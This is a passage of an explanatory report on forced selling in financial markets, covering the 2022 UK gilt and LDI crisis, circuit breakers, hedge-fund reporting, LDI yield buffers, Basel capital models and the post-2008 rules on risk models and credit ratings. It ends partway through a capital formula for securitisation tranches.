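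Henning and colleagues estimate that LDI and pension funds faced about £66bn of collateral calls between the mini-budget and the Bank's intervention, about 80% of them on repo. But the funds sold only about £6bn of gilts, net of purchases, in that time. They had trouble finding buyers, and Cunliffe reported that some had tried to sell and failed.

At 11am on 28 September, the Bank announced that it would buy up to £5bn of long-dated gilts a day until 14 October. The 30-year yield fell by more than one percentage point that day. The Bank bought only at fairly low prices, so that funds would sell to it only as a last resort. In its first six auctions it accepted £3.7bn of the £10.4bn of gilts that sellers offered.

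The Bank had considered lending through commercial banks instead. Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) explain in *Financial stability buy/sell tools* that the Bank decided against this because the funds needed to reduce their debt. The fixed end date put pressure on schemes to supply cash and on funds to sell while the Bank was still buying.

The short respite ended on 10 October, when the 30-year inflation-linked gilt yield rose by about 0.6 percentage points. In a second letter, Cunliffe (2022) wrote that many funds would not know until that week how much cash their schemes could provide, so they were likely to sell most heavily in the last week of the programme. They planned to sell many inflation-linked gilts, which the Bank was not yet buying.

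The Bank doubled its daily limit to £10bn that day. It also began to accept lower-quality corporate bonds as collateral for loans to banks, to help them lend to their pension clients. On 11 October it added inflation-linked gilts to its purchases. It stopped buying on 14 October, as planned, after spending £19.3bn, including £7.2bn on inflation-linked gilts. Between 29 November and 12 January 2023, it sold everything it had bought.

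LDI and pension funds sold about £37bn of gilts over the whole intervention, according to Henning and colleagues. Pinter and colleagues give a lower figure of £25.3bn by the end of October, partly because they leave out gilts that schemes held in their own accounts. LDI funds also raised an estimated £33bn from pension schemes, which sold other assets or used their cash.

### How much forced selling lowered prices

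The effect of forced selling is hard to separate from that of the mini-budget, because both lowered gilt prices, and LDI funds tended to own the gilts most sensitive to yields. Pinter and colleagues compared gilts that LDI funds had held heavily at the start of September with gilts of similar maturity that the funds had held less, using trades made in the same hour of the same day. The mini-budget should have affected both groups about equally, so any gap that opened between their prices was probably due to LDI selling.

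The prices of the gilts that LDI funds held heavily and the other gilts moved together in the weeks before the mini-budget. By 27 September, the heavily held gilts had become 6.87% cheaper relative to the others. The gap closed when the Bank intervened, reopened to 7.77% by 11 October and disappeared by the end of the month. As in August 2007, the recovery is evidence of forced selling.

Pinter and colleagues made a second comparison to isolate the effect of pooled funds, and a simpler one that did not adjust for maturity. The average price of gilts with maturities of 10 to 30 years fell by about 15% after the mini-budget, so each estimate can be expressed as a share of that fall:

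| Gilts compared | Discount in late September | Share of the 15% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Held heavily by LDI funds, against others of similar maturity | 6.87% | 46% |
| Held heavily by pooled LDI funds, against others of similar maturity and similar total LDI holdings | 9.29% | 62% |
| The third that LDI funds held most, against the third they held least | 16.7% | more than all of it |

The first two figures explain why Pinter and colleagues write in their abstract of discounts "on the order of 10%" and attribute roughly half of the fall to forced selling. *What caused the LDI crisis?*, a shorter account by Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, gives the more conservative figure of about 7%, also roughly half of the fall. The 9.29% estimate is less certain because prices of the gilts that pooled funds favoured were already slipping relative to other gilts in early September. If that trend had continued,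 the estimate would be 4%. The 16.7% estimate is too high because LDI funds held longer-dated gilts, which would have fallen further anyway.

Even the conservative estimate measures a gap between similar gilts rather than directly measuring how much forced selling lowered gilt prices overall. The true effect may be larger, because LDI sales probably also lowered the prices of gilts that the funds hardly owned. But such a gap can also widen without much change in overall prices.

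Pinter and colleagues reply that their estimated discount closely tracked average gilt returns and accounted for 76% of the variation. This supports their estimate less than it seems to, because bad fiscal news would lower all gilt prices and force LDI funds to sell at the same time. "Roughly half" is a reasonable but imprecise estimate, and would correspond to a feedback gain of about 0.5 if the Bank had not interrupted the process.

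The shortage of buyers made the forced sales more damaging. Insurers and other asset managers already held long-dated gilts and were losing money on them too. Hedge funds had bet about £200bn on falling gilt prices, so they were making large profits and could have bought. They bought some gilts on 26 and 27 September, but £3.8bn of the £8.6bn they bought in the two weeks after the mini-budget came on the morning of the 28th, before the Bank's announcement. Pinter and colleagues suspect that the funds were waiting for prices to reach their lowest point, perhaps because they expected the Bank to step in. The researchers call this evidence indicative, since other constraints may also have held the funds back.

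### The case for blaming fiscal policy

Wilkins, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, attributes the jump in yields mainly to investors' doubts about the government's fiscal plans. The timing supports this view. On 22 September, the day before the mini-budget, the Bank raised interest rates and confirmed that it would start selling gilts from its holdings. Long-term yields rose by 0.2 percentage points that day, in line with yields in other countries, and the much larger rise began the next day. Wilkins had an interest in defending the Bank, but daily yields are public, so readers can check the timing.

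Prime Minister Liz Truss and her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, blamed global conditions. Cunliffe replied that US and eurozone rates had risen far less than British ones, according to City A.M.'s *Mini budget market turmoil partly triggered BoE emergency intervention, dep governor says*. Chen and Kemp add that the Bank's purchases lowered yields only briefly. Yields fell and stayed down only after the government dropped its corporation tax cut on 14 October and most of its other tax cuts on 17 October.

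LDI funds' gilt sales also levelled off after 14 October, so the end of forced selling and the change in fiscal policy could each explain why yields stayed lower. The price gap had reopened in early October, which also suggests that forced sales contributed to the second rise in yields.

Still, the fiscal explanation of how the crisis started is correct. The LDI funds in Pinter and colleagues' data were net buyers of gilts in the weeks before the mini-budget and started selling only after it. But whether such a shock would make the gilt market collapse within four trading days depended on how LDI funds had borrowed and how quickly they could obtain cash.

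### Why pooled funds sold most

Pooled funds owned 19% of the assets in Pinter and colleagues' sample, but they sold a larger share of their gilts than single-client funds did, by about 12 percentage points in the week after the mini-budget. The analysis compared funds with the same manager and gilts of similar duration, and adjusted for leverage, so differences between managers' models are unlikely to explain the gap.

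A pooled fund typically had more than 20 small schemes as investors, and each had to agree to pay in more money. Schemes often had to sell other assets first and get their trustees' approval, which could take one or two weeks, but the collateral calls required cash by the next morning. Each scheme also had a reason to wait for the others, because paying promptly would have helped to rescue the investments of schemes that did not.

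Life insurers had similar obligations and also owned many long-dated bonds. They paid nearly £70bn of margin on derivatives in the third quarter of 2022 but sold almost no gilts. Pinter and colleagues attribute this to insurers holding derivatives on their own balance sheets, which let them use their other assets to meet collateral calls. This comparison is less controlled than the one between LDI funds, because insurers owned more corporate bonds and fewer government bonds than pension schemes did.

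Pinter and colleagues calculate that at the end of August, pension schemes and their LDI funds together had £320bn more than they needed to cover pensions and debts. The LDI funds' borrowing equalled 49% of their own assets but only 9% of the combined total. But lenders to an LDI fund had a claim only on that fund's assets. In the earlier example, after the one-point rise in yields, £240 of gilts backed the £200 loan. If the scheme had borrowed the money itself, its other £200 of assets would also have backed the loan.

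The gilt crisis differed from the losses on mortgage securities, where investors had badly misjudged what they owned. LDI worked as intended, because losses on the hedge came with a fall in the value of the schemes' pension liabilities. Different valuation models for each scheme would not have helped much if the schemes had still borrowed on the same collateral terms and taken as long to raise cash. Different holdings might have helped. Wilkins notes that Dutch pension investors, who owned a wider range of bonds and had less leverage, did not cause broader market stress, although yields also rose less in the Netherlands.

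Pinter and colleagues conclude that the separation between schemes and their LDI funds mattered more than the amount of leverage. Removing that separation is difficult because, as a reader of their shorter article pointed out, UK schemes can generally borrow only to meet temporary cash needs. Lower leverage inside the LDI fund would also have reduced the sales. If the scheme in the example had put in £150 to hold the same £300 of gilts, the one-point rise in yields would have required sales of £60 instead of £120, but the scheme would have had £50 less to invest in shares.

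## Trading halts, fund reporting and liquidity buffers after the crises

The Bank of England stopped the forced gilt sales of 2022 by buying gilts. Regulators have also adopted permanent measures against forced selling. US exchanges halt trading after a large fall in share prices, US hedge fund managers send regulators confidential reports, and many LDI funds must hold enough capital to survive a large rise in yields. Only the capital requirement has clearly reduced how much firms have to sell at once. It has not yet been tested by a shock as sudden as the one in 2022.

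### Circuit breakers

After the 1987 crash, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended circuit breakers, including price limits and trading halts. A halt gives buyers time to work out why others are selling and to raise money. The task force saw shares, share-index futures and options as a single market, so it wanted exchanges to coordinate their halts. Otherwise, a halt in share trading in New York could send sellers to the futures and options markets in Chicago.

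US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again if it falls 13%, except in the last 35 minutes of the day. If it falls 20%, they close until the next day. Applied to the Dow on 19 October 1987, these rules would have halted trading at 2,089 and 1,954 and closed the market at 1,797, about 60 points above the actual close. Portfolio insurers' formulas would still have required the same sales at each price. A halt can reduce such sales only indirectly, by attracting buyers who keep the price from falling further.

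Before 2020 the market-wide circuit breaker had tripped only once, on 27 October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* (2020). In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell by about 9% and recovered much of the loss within minutes, without reaching the 10% threshold then in force. The consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better, according to the stock exchange IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020). Regulators then approved lower thresholds, measured on the S&P 500 instead of the Dow.

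They also introduced price limits for individual shares. Trades in a large company's shares must normally stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price is stuck at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, exchanges pause trading in the share for five minutes.

These limits worked badly on 24 August 2015. The S&P 500 fell by about 5% soon after trading opened, too little for a market-wide halt, but hundreds of shares and exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade as one) hit their own limits. Dealers usually buy such a fund when it becomes cheaper than the shares it holds. That morning they had trouble valuing and hedging the funds because some of those shares were not trading. Several funds fell much further than their holdings. The halts kept some buyers away, much as the breakdown of index arbitrage had in 1987.

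China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. It halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 and 7 January 2016 the market fell 5%, then reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening, and the regulator suspended the system. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices and added to volatility and speculation. The thresholds were probably part of the problem, because after the first halt Chinese investors were only two percentage points away from being unable to sell for the rest of the day. In the United States, the market would have had to fall another six points to trigger a second halt, which would have lasted only 15 minutes.

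### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

Investors who expect a trading halt have a reason to sell before it starts, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a circuit breaker. With one, volatility and trading rise sharply as the price nears the threshold. In an earlier version of the paper (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), the breaker also lowers the share price and makes a fall to the threshold more likely. Leveraged investors have the most to fear from a halt, because they cannot reduce their positions while it lasts.

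However, this result depends on what investors know. In the model, they trade to share risk. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that models in which some investors are better informed than others, such as one by Greenwald and Stein (1991), are more favorable to circuit breakers. A pause could also help the uninformed buyers in Gennotte and Leland's account of the 1987 crash if they used it to find out who was selling.

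The US circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, each time after prices had fallen 7%. Researchers disagree about what happened just before the halts. The Golub Center observed large falls that seemed to accelerate towards the threshold, while the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading. Neither observation is conclusive, because a study of the four days on which prices reached the threshold will tend to find steep falls just before it, whether or not the threshold caused them, and the federation's members run the halts, so they have an interest in the result.

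*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a few shares that rose to their daily price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of triggering a market-wide halt. But this finding concerns purchases in a falling market, so it is weak evidence about forced sellers.

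The evidence on what followed the March 2020 halts is more favourable. According to *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, shares were more volatile and cost more to trade just after reopening, but investors bought more of the ones that had fallen furthest. The New York Stock Exchange reported that on three of the four days, the market stayed close to 7% down for most of the session after the halt. Hui Chen, one of the modellers, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether so many halts had been necessary when the economy was suffering a real shock.

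The halts therefore seem to have brought in some buyers in 2020, but they left sellers' leverage, collateral terms and risk limits unchanged. They also would not have stopped trading in most of the other episodes. The index did not fall far enough to trigger a halt in August 2007, and LTCM's swaps and the gilts sold in 2022 did not trade on stock exchanges.

### What hedge funds report

After LTCM's rescue, the President's Working Group recommended in 1999 that large hedge funds publish financial information every quarter, including a measure of their market risk. Congress did not pass the necessary legislation, so in August 2007 regulators still had no regular reports on what most hedge funds owned or borrowed.

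The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led to Form PF, a confidential report that managers of private funds send to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It covers the funds' size, leverage, borrowing and exposure to broad types of asset. Large hedge fund managers must file within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Since late 2023 they have also had to report some emergencies within 72 hours, such as a fund losing a fifth of its capital in ten business days.

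This design is poorly suited to finding a crowded trade. If Form PF had existed in 2007, regulators might not have received the quantitative funds' end-of-June figures until the end of August, three weeks after the losses. The figures would have shown high leverage and large positions in shares, but not that the funds owned the same ones. An emergency report would have come sooner, but only after a fund had lost heavily.

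In February 2024 the SEC and the CFTC adopted amendments to Form PF that would require more detail about each fund's exposures, borrowing, lenders and liquidity, according to Proskauer's *SEC Again Extends Form PF Compliance Deadline to October 1 2026* (2025). Managers have not had to comply yet, because the agencies have moved the deadline from March 2025 to June, then to October 2025, October 2026 and now 1 July 2027 (Deloitte, *SEC Chairman Announces Further Extension of Compliance Date for Amendments to Form*, 2026). Caroline Crenshaw, an SEC commissioner, objected to the third delay, saying that the agency was putting off the amendments for "as long as it takes – to undo them", as quoted in Find Know Do's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline*.

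In April 2026 the SEC and CFTC proposed to collect less data on private funds through Form PF. The proposal would raise the filing threshold for managers from $150m to $1bn of private fund assets, and the threshold for a large hedge fund manager from $1.5bn to $10bn (SEC, 2026). About half of the managers would stop filing, but the SEC estimates that the rest hold more than 90% of the assets, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens* (2026). The existing form, including the emergency reports, remains in force in the meantime.

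The $10bn threshold is the more worrying change for spotting crowded trades. The thresholds count assets bought with borrowed money, so a fund with LTCM's $125bn balance sheet would still have to file in full. Many funds copying its trades might not have to, even though their combined sales could do as much damage.

Form PF filings are confidential, so it is hard to tell whether they have ever exposed a crowded trade in time. The agencies use them to examine and investigate fund managers, as Bloomberg Law reports in *SEC Proposes Narrowing Hedge Fund Reporting Requirements* (2026). There is no well-known case in which a filing led regulators to reduce a crowded trade before it collapsed.

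The Bank of England has a better example, based on records of individual loans instead of fund reports. In December 2025 it warned that hedge funds' net borrowing through gilt repo had reached almost £100bn. Finadium's *BoE stability report highlights gilt repo, flags future leverage ratio changes* says a few funds accounted for more than 90% of it. If lenders stopped renewing these very short-term loans, the funds might have to sell their gilts quickly.

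Three months later, many of the hedge funds sold gilts. The conflict in the Middle East, which began in late February 2026, pushed up energy prices and expected interest rates. By mid-April the funds' net gilt repo borrowing had fallen by about 40%. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), they sold about twice as many gilts as pension funds and insurers had sold in 2022 before the Bank intervened, and the sales amplified some of the rises in yields. Measured by sensitivity to yields, the sales were only about 25% larger than in 2022, because the hedge funds sold shorter-dated gilts.

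The data had therefore identified the right investors in time, but the warning did not stop them from selling together. The warning also concerned a trade in which many funds had borrowed to exploit small differences between the prices of gilts and gilt futures, and they largely kept these positions. They mainly closed bets on short-term interest rates. By late June their borrowing was back up to about £85bn. The Bank still has only a partial view of the risks hedge funds take and of who ultimately owns gilts.

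### How much yields can rise before an LDI fund fails

An LDI fund's yield buffer is the rise in gilt yields that would wipe out its capital. Roughly,

yield buffer = 1 / (leverage × duration)

The LDI fund in the earlier example had leverage of 3 and gilts with a duration of 20 years, so its buffer was 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points. With a buffer of 3 points, its leverage could be no more than about 1.7, and with £100 of capital it could hold £167 of gilts instead of £300. If yields then rose by one point, it would lose £33 and have to sell £22 of gilts to return to its original leverage, compared with £120 before. (The formula is slightly cautious, because each further rise in yields costs a bond less than the one before.)

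Authorities in three countries set and enforce the buffer. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise of about 2.5 points, and the UK's Pensions Regulator included this in its guidance for pension schemes in April 2023. Many schemes invest through funds based in Ireland or Luxembourg, where regulators legally require a buffer of at least 3 points. The Irish rule has applied to existing funds since 29 July 2024, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Liability Driven Investment (LDI) Funds*.

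A strict minimum could force funds to sell gilts to restore their buffers after every rise in yields, causing the sales it is meant to prevent. The Irish rule therefore lets a fund's average buffer fall below 3 points in one month out of four, and the regulator can suspend the minimum after a market-wide shock.

The Central Bank of Ireland later estimated that the median buffer of Irish LDI funds had fallen to about 2.25 points by June 2022. The forced sales that autumn came mostly from funds with buffers below 3 points. Since July 2024 the median has stayed between 3.5 and 4.5 points. If yields had jumped by 1.5 points in June 2022, the funds would have needed £48bn, or 40% of their capital, to restore their buffers to 3 points. After the same jump in September 2025, they would have needed £9bn, or 11%.

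This improvement is partly due to the funds shrinking. Higher interest rates improved pension schemes' finances, so the schemes needed less leverage, and many transferred their pensions to insurers. Based on these figures, the Irish funds' capital fell from about £120bn to £82bn. At the 2022 ratio, the smaller funds would still have needed about £33bn, so lower leverage and other changes within the funds explain roughly three-fifths of the drop, and their smaller size explains the rest. The Central Bank of Ireland is assessing its own rule here, but the improvement would still be big even if its estimates were far off.

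### The gilt sell-offs of 2025 and 2026

Gilt yields rose in January 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, and the buffers held both times, though the weakest funds came fairly close to the 3-point minimum. In January 2025, funds with buffers below 3.5 points owned just over 30% of the Irish funds' gilts, and among pooled funds the share was about 60%. The overall share was close to zero in February 2026 but rose to 20% by April. No fund had used the permission to go below 3 points.

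In 2026 the Bank of England also found the LDI sector resilient. Asset managers, insurers and pension funds bought many of the gilts that hedge funds were selling. Funds, insurers and other non-banks faced collateral calls of about £0.4bn on interest-rate derivatives between 27 February and 9 March, compared with about £13bn in the autumn of 2022.

The 2026 episode was milder than the 2022 one. Long-term yields rose less, and pension funds gained on their inflation swaps because expected inflation rose. The hedge funds spread their sales over a month, while pension funds and insurers had concentrated theirs in a week in 2022. The buffers probably helped, but the 2026 episode is not evidence of how funds would cope with another shock like that of September 2022.

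### When about 50 firms rehearsed a crisis

The Bank of England (2024) ran an exercise called the system-wide exploratory scenario, in which about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, funds and clearing houses said how they would respond to a market shock. The Bank then examined how their actions would affect one another, whereas an ordinary stress test checks whether each firm would survive. In the scenario, gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points over ten business days, corporate bonds fell sharply and a hedge fund defaulted. After the first round, the Bank worsened the scenario's credit conditions to reflect the firms' answers and asked them to reconsider.

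Funds, insurers and other non-banks faced collateral calls of about £94bn, most of which they met by pledging securities rather than selling them. LDI funds survived, but they asked pension schemes for £16.5bn to rebuild their buffers within about a week. Many schemes planned to raise some of this by withdrawing money from corporate bond funds, which would then have to sell about £7bn of assets.

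The buffers therefore moved part of the forced selling from gilts to corporate bonds, a much smaller market. The Bank judged that about half of the £7bn of sales could be in sterling. Banks were willing to take only about £4bn of highly rated sterling corporate bonds onto their books. Pension schemes' sales alone could have used up most of that capacity, and other firms wanted to sell too. The Bank concluded that the market could suddenly become illiquid.

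The gilt market absorbed the sales but had little capacity left. The sales used about 70% of the amount that banks were prepared to buy before demanding a larger profit margin. Another £0.5bn of long-dated gilts, a small amount for this market, would have used up the rest.

Many funds had also expected to borrow more through repo, but banks would have agreed to increase loans to fewer than one in five of the clients in the exercise. Each bank was being sensible, since it could not tell which clients might default. The funds could not have discovered the problem by testing their own portfolios, because each assumed that its bank would lend.

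These results describe what firms said they would do with the positions they held on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds were then net lenders in the gilt repo market but have since become large borrowers. In January 2025 the Bank opened applications for a facility that can lend cash against gilts to insurers, pension funds and LDI funds, but not to hedge funds, when the market breaks down.

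## Rules on risk models and credit ratings after the crises

Before 2008, regulators relied on banks' own risk models and on credit ratings to decide how much capital a bank needed. They have since limited how far a favourable model can lower that requirement, and US regulators have removed ratings from most of their rules. In several cases, regulators replaced many private judgements with one official formula that firms now share.

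### How banks came to set their own capital

The Basel rules that let banks use value-at-risk (VaR) models for trading positions also set much of each model's design. A bank had to use at least a year of data to estimate the ten-day loss that it had a 1% chance of exceeding, and its supervisor had to approve the model.

Basel II, agreed in 2004, extended this approach to loans. Under its most advanced option, a bank estimated p, the probability that a borrower would default within a year, and the share of the loan it would then lose. It put both figures into an official formula based on Vasicek's model of a loan pool, with the correlation set by the Basel Committee. For mortgages the correlation is 0.15, and the capital has to cover losses in all but the worst year in 1,000:

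capital per dollar = loss share × {N[(N⁻¹(p) + 3.09√0.15) / √0.85] − p}

If the probability of default, p, is 1% and the bank expects to lose 20% of a defaulted loan, it needs about $2m of capital for $100m of mortgages. If it can persuade its supervisor that p is 0.5%, it needs about $1.2m. The older rules required $4m. Banks therefore had a strong reason to produce low estimates of p, and they all used the same assumption about how loans default together.

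Approval could also make the estimates more alike. A supervisor cannot observe a loan's true probability of default, so the obvious check is to compare one bank's figures with another's. A bank with an unusual method has more to explain than one using a method the supervisor has already accepted elsewhere. A 2013 European directive requires supervisors to compare banks' models every year, but forbids them to correct outliers in ways that "lead to standardisation or preferred methods" or "cause herd behaviour".

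### Stressed VaR and expected shortfall

In July 2009 the Basel Committee added a charge for stressed VaR, which applies price data from a year of severe market stress to the bank's current positions. Suppose a bank has a VaR of $10m, and volatility in the stress year was three times today's level. Its stressed VaR is $30m, and its capital requirement is a multiple of the $40m total. If current volatility doubles, the total rises to $50m, so the requirement increases by 25%. Under VaR alone, it would have doubled. The requirement also falls less when markets are calm than it would under VaR alone.

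The change did not affect the limits that banks set for their own traders, which could still force sales when volatility rose. It also gave banks a new assumption in common. Each bank has to choose a year that was bad for its own portfolio, but for many large banks that year is likely to include late 2008. Assets that did well then, such as US government bonds, may look safe to all of these banks.

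The Basel Committee's next set of trading rules, published in 2016 and revised in 2019, replaced VaR with expected shortfall. This is the average loss on the worst days, where VaR gives only the loss at which those days begin. At the 97.5% level that the rules use,

expected shortfall = (1/0.025) × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from 0.975 to 1

Here VaR(u) is the value-at-risk at level u. Suppose two portfolios each lose $10m or more on 25 days in 1,000. The first loses exactly $10m on each of those days, while the second loses $10m on 20 of them and $100m on the other five. Both have a 99% VaR of $10m. Expected shortfall, the average loss on those 25 days, is $10m for the first and (20 × 10 + 5 × 100)/25, or $28m, for the second. Because expected shortfall includes losses beyond the VaR threshold, a trader can no longer hide a rare, enormous loss there.

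Replacing VaR at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5% makes almost no difference for normally distributed returns, because the two measures equal 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. Both double when volatility doubles, so a bank that limits its traders by expected shortfall would have to sell just as much as one that uses VaR. The new capital rules reduce this effect by basing expected shortfall on a stress period. They also assume that positions take between 10 and 120 days to sell, depending on the type of asset. These periods don't account for how many other banks hold the asset, so they would not have revealed the crowded trades of 1998.

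### Two limits on what a model can save

The leverage ratio, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2010, requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk. For the $100m of mortgages above, that is $3m, more than the model's $2m (the two rules count slightly different kinds of capital). A better model or a calmer market does not lower this requirement. A loss can still push a bank below the minimum and force it to sell assets. A bank at the minimum also has a reason to swap safe assets for riskier ones, because the ratio requires the same capital for both.

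The output floor, agreed in 2017, limits how far a bank's models can lower its total capital requirement. The bank's risk-weighted assets, the figure its capital requirement is based on, must be at least 72.5% of what the official standardised formulas would give. If those formulas imply capital of $10bn, the bank's models can reduce it to no less than $7.25bn. Once a bank reaches the floor, its own estimates stop affecting its total requirement, which then rises and falls with the standardised formulas.

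### The trading rules in late 2026

The Basel Committee's members originally agreed to apply the new trading rules from January 2022. By early December 2026, Canada and Japan had implemented them, but they were still not binding in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom.

The US agencies proposed a new version in March 2026. It would make a standardised formula the default and allow internal models only if supervisors approve them for each trading desk, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that on 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she expected the central bank to finalise its new capital rules that month. The rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce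 Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026), so probably in mid-2027. The proposals would cut large banks' capital requirements by about 5%, whereas the 2023 plan they replaced would have raised them by up to 20%, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026).

The EU has postponed the trading rules twice. In June 2026 the Commission adopted a softer version to run for three years from 1 January 2027, provided that neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected (European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*). Banks whose capital requirements would rise can apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. A test of whether a trading desk's model explains its actual profits and losses will not affect capital requirements during those years. The UK plans to apply most of the Basel package from January 2027 but to delay the part on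 internal trading models until January 2028 (Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026)).

European and British regulators each gave delays elsewhere as a reason for their own. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) cites competitiveness, growth, and uncertainty over when other major jurisdictions would adopt the standards. Hedge funds in 2007 were similarly reluctant to be the first to cut their leverage.

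Few banks have chosen internal models under the new rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) describes their adoption worldwide as "very limited". Banks can use their own model for a risk only if they can find enough real prices for it, and many cannot. The usual alternative is the standardised formula, so more of the world's trading capital may come to depend on a single method.

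### Different answers to the same question

The Basel Committee tested how much banks' models differed by giving 15 large banks the same hypothetical trading portfolios. The results, published in January 2013, varied widely. For one diversified portfolio, the capital requirement ranged from about €13m to about €34m. Part of the gap arose because some supervisors demanded a higher multiple of VaR than others, but much of it came from the banks' modelling choices, such as how many years of prices to use.

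A similar exercise on loans, published that July, found that banks ranked borrowers in much the same order of risk but disagreed about how likely each was to default.

Regulators saw these results as a reason to make requirements more consistent, because the bank with the lowest figure may have too little capital. The 2026 US proposal also aims to "improve the consistency of requirements across U.S. firms", according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks (OCC, 2026).

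The test portfolios are weak evidence of whether banks would sell together. If volatility doubles, an estimate of €13m and one of €34m may both double, and both banks may have to halve their positions. Forced selling depends on how fast each estimate reacts. In the earlier example of a 5% fall in prices, the bank that weighted every day equally had nothing to sell, while the one that gave the latest day more weight had to sell a third of its position. A rule that made both banks use the same weights would make their capital easier to compare, but also make their sales more likely to coincide. The loan exercise is more worrying on this point, because banks that agree on which borrowers are riskiest may stop lending to the same ones.

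A shared formula with fixed weights avoids the problem of timing because it does not react to volatility. But if it underestimates the risk of an asset, every bank has the same reason to buy that asset, as American banks had with AAA tranches under the 2001 capital rule.

The Federal Reserve's annual stress test has raised the same issue. The Fed uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession, and the result helps set the bank's capital requirement. In 2013 its chairman, Ben Bernanke, warned of a "model monoculture" in which banks copy the Fed's methods instead of developing their own. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* notes that fewer banks now have to run their own tests. All banks with more than $10bn of assets once did, but most of those below $250bn are now exempt, and only the eight that regulators class as globally systemically important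 must run one every year.

The Fed long kept many details of its stress test models private. In September 2026 its board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on the models and scenarios every year (Campbell (2026), *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Supporters argued that publication would make the test fairer and more reliable, since outsiders could find mistakes. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, had objected that banks would game the published models, shift into riskier assets and neglect their own risk management (FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*). The rating agencies' history lends support to both sides. Outside scrutiny might have exposed the agencies' assumptions about house prices, but banks also used the agencies' free software to find the riskiest pool that would still get an AAA rating.

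### Guidance on model risk covers one bank at a time

The main US guidance on banks' use of models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. It told banks to list and document their models and to have each one challenged by people who had not built it. These reviewers were to check the model's theory and data, compare its predictions with what happened, and repeat the review regularly. The same standards applied to models bought from suppliers.

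A bank that followed this advice in 2006 might have noticed that its mortgage data covered almost no periods when house prices fell, but it would not have learned how many other banks relied on the same data. SR 11-7 asked each bank to consider common assumptions and methods only across its own models.

On 17 April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version is less demanding and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30bn of assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It keeps the advice on common assumptions, which still applies only within one bank. It notes that similar models at two banks may carry different risks, but only to explain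 why each bank should tailor its controls.

The guidance allows a bank to assess a model partly by comparing it with other models, which could conceal an error that the models share. Banks that compared their CDO valuations through the Totem service were reassured when their values were close to the average, but that average was itself based on the standard formula.

The guidance covers traditional statistical models and simpler kinds of AI. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can act with little supervision, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a machine-learning credit score but not an AI agent that approves loans. The agencies also planned to ask for public information on AI models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

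In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework creates no new requirements for banks (National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026)). Examiners may consider how much harm a system could do, whether its actions can be reversed, and whether the bank built it or depends on an outside supplier (Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026)).

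Asking banks about their suppliers could also show a supervisor how many of them use the same AI model, which a single bank cannot easily find out. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that US regulators were already asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI and how they controlled autonomous agents. The reported questions were mostly about cyberattacks and systems exceeding their authority, which are problems that could start at one bank and spread. A lending or trading model shared by many banks could cause trouble even if it worked as designed at each of them.

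### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to remove its rules' reliance on credit ratings and substitute another standard of creditworthiness. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency redefined "investment grade" for the bonds that national banks may buy. A bank must now determine for itself that the risk of default is low and that it can expect full and timely repayment. It may still consult ratings, but a high rating is not enough on its own.

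Tranches needed a figure instead of a judgement, so in 2013 bank regulators adopted a formula for them. Let A and D be the levels of loss at which a tranche starts to lose money and is wiped out, and w the share of loans seriously behind on their payments. For a pool of ordinary mortgages,

K = 0.04(1 − w) + 0.5w

If A is at least K, the capital needed per dollar of the tranche is

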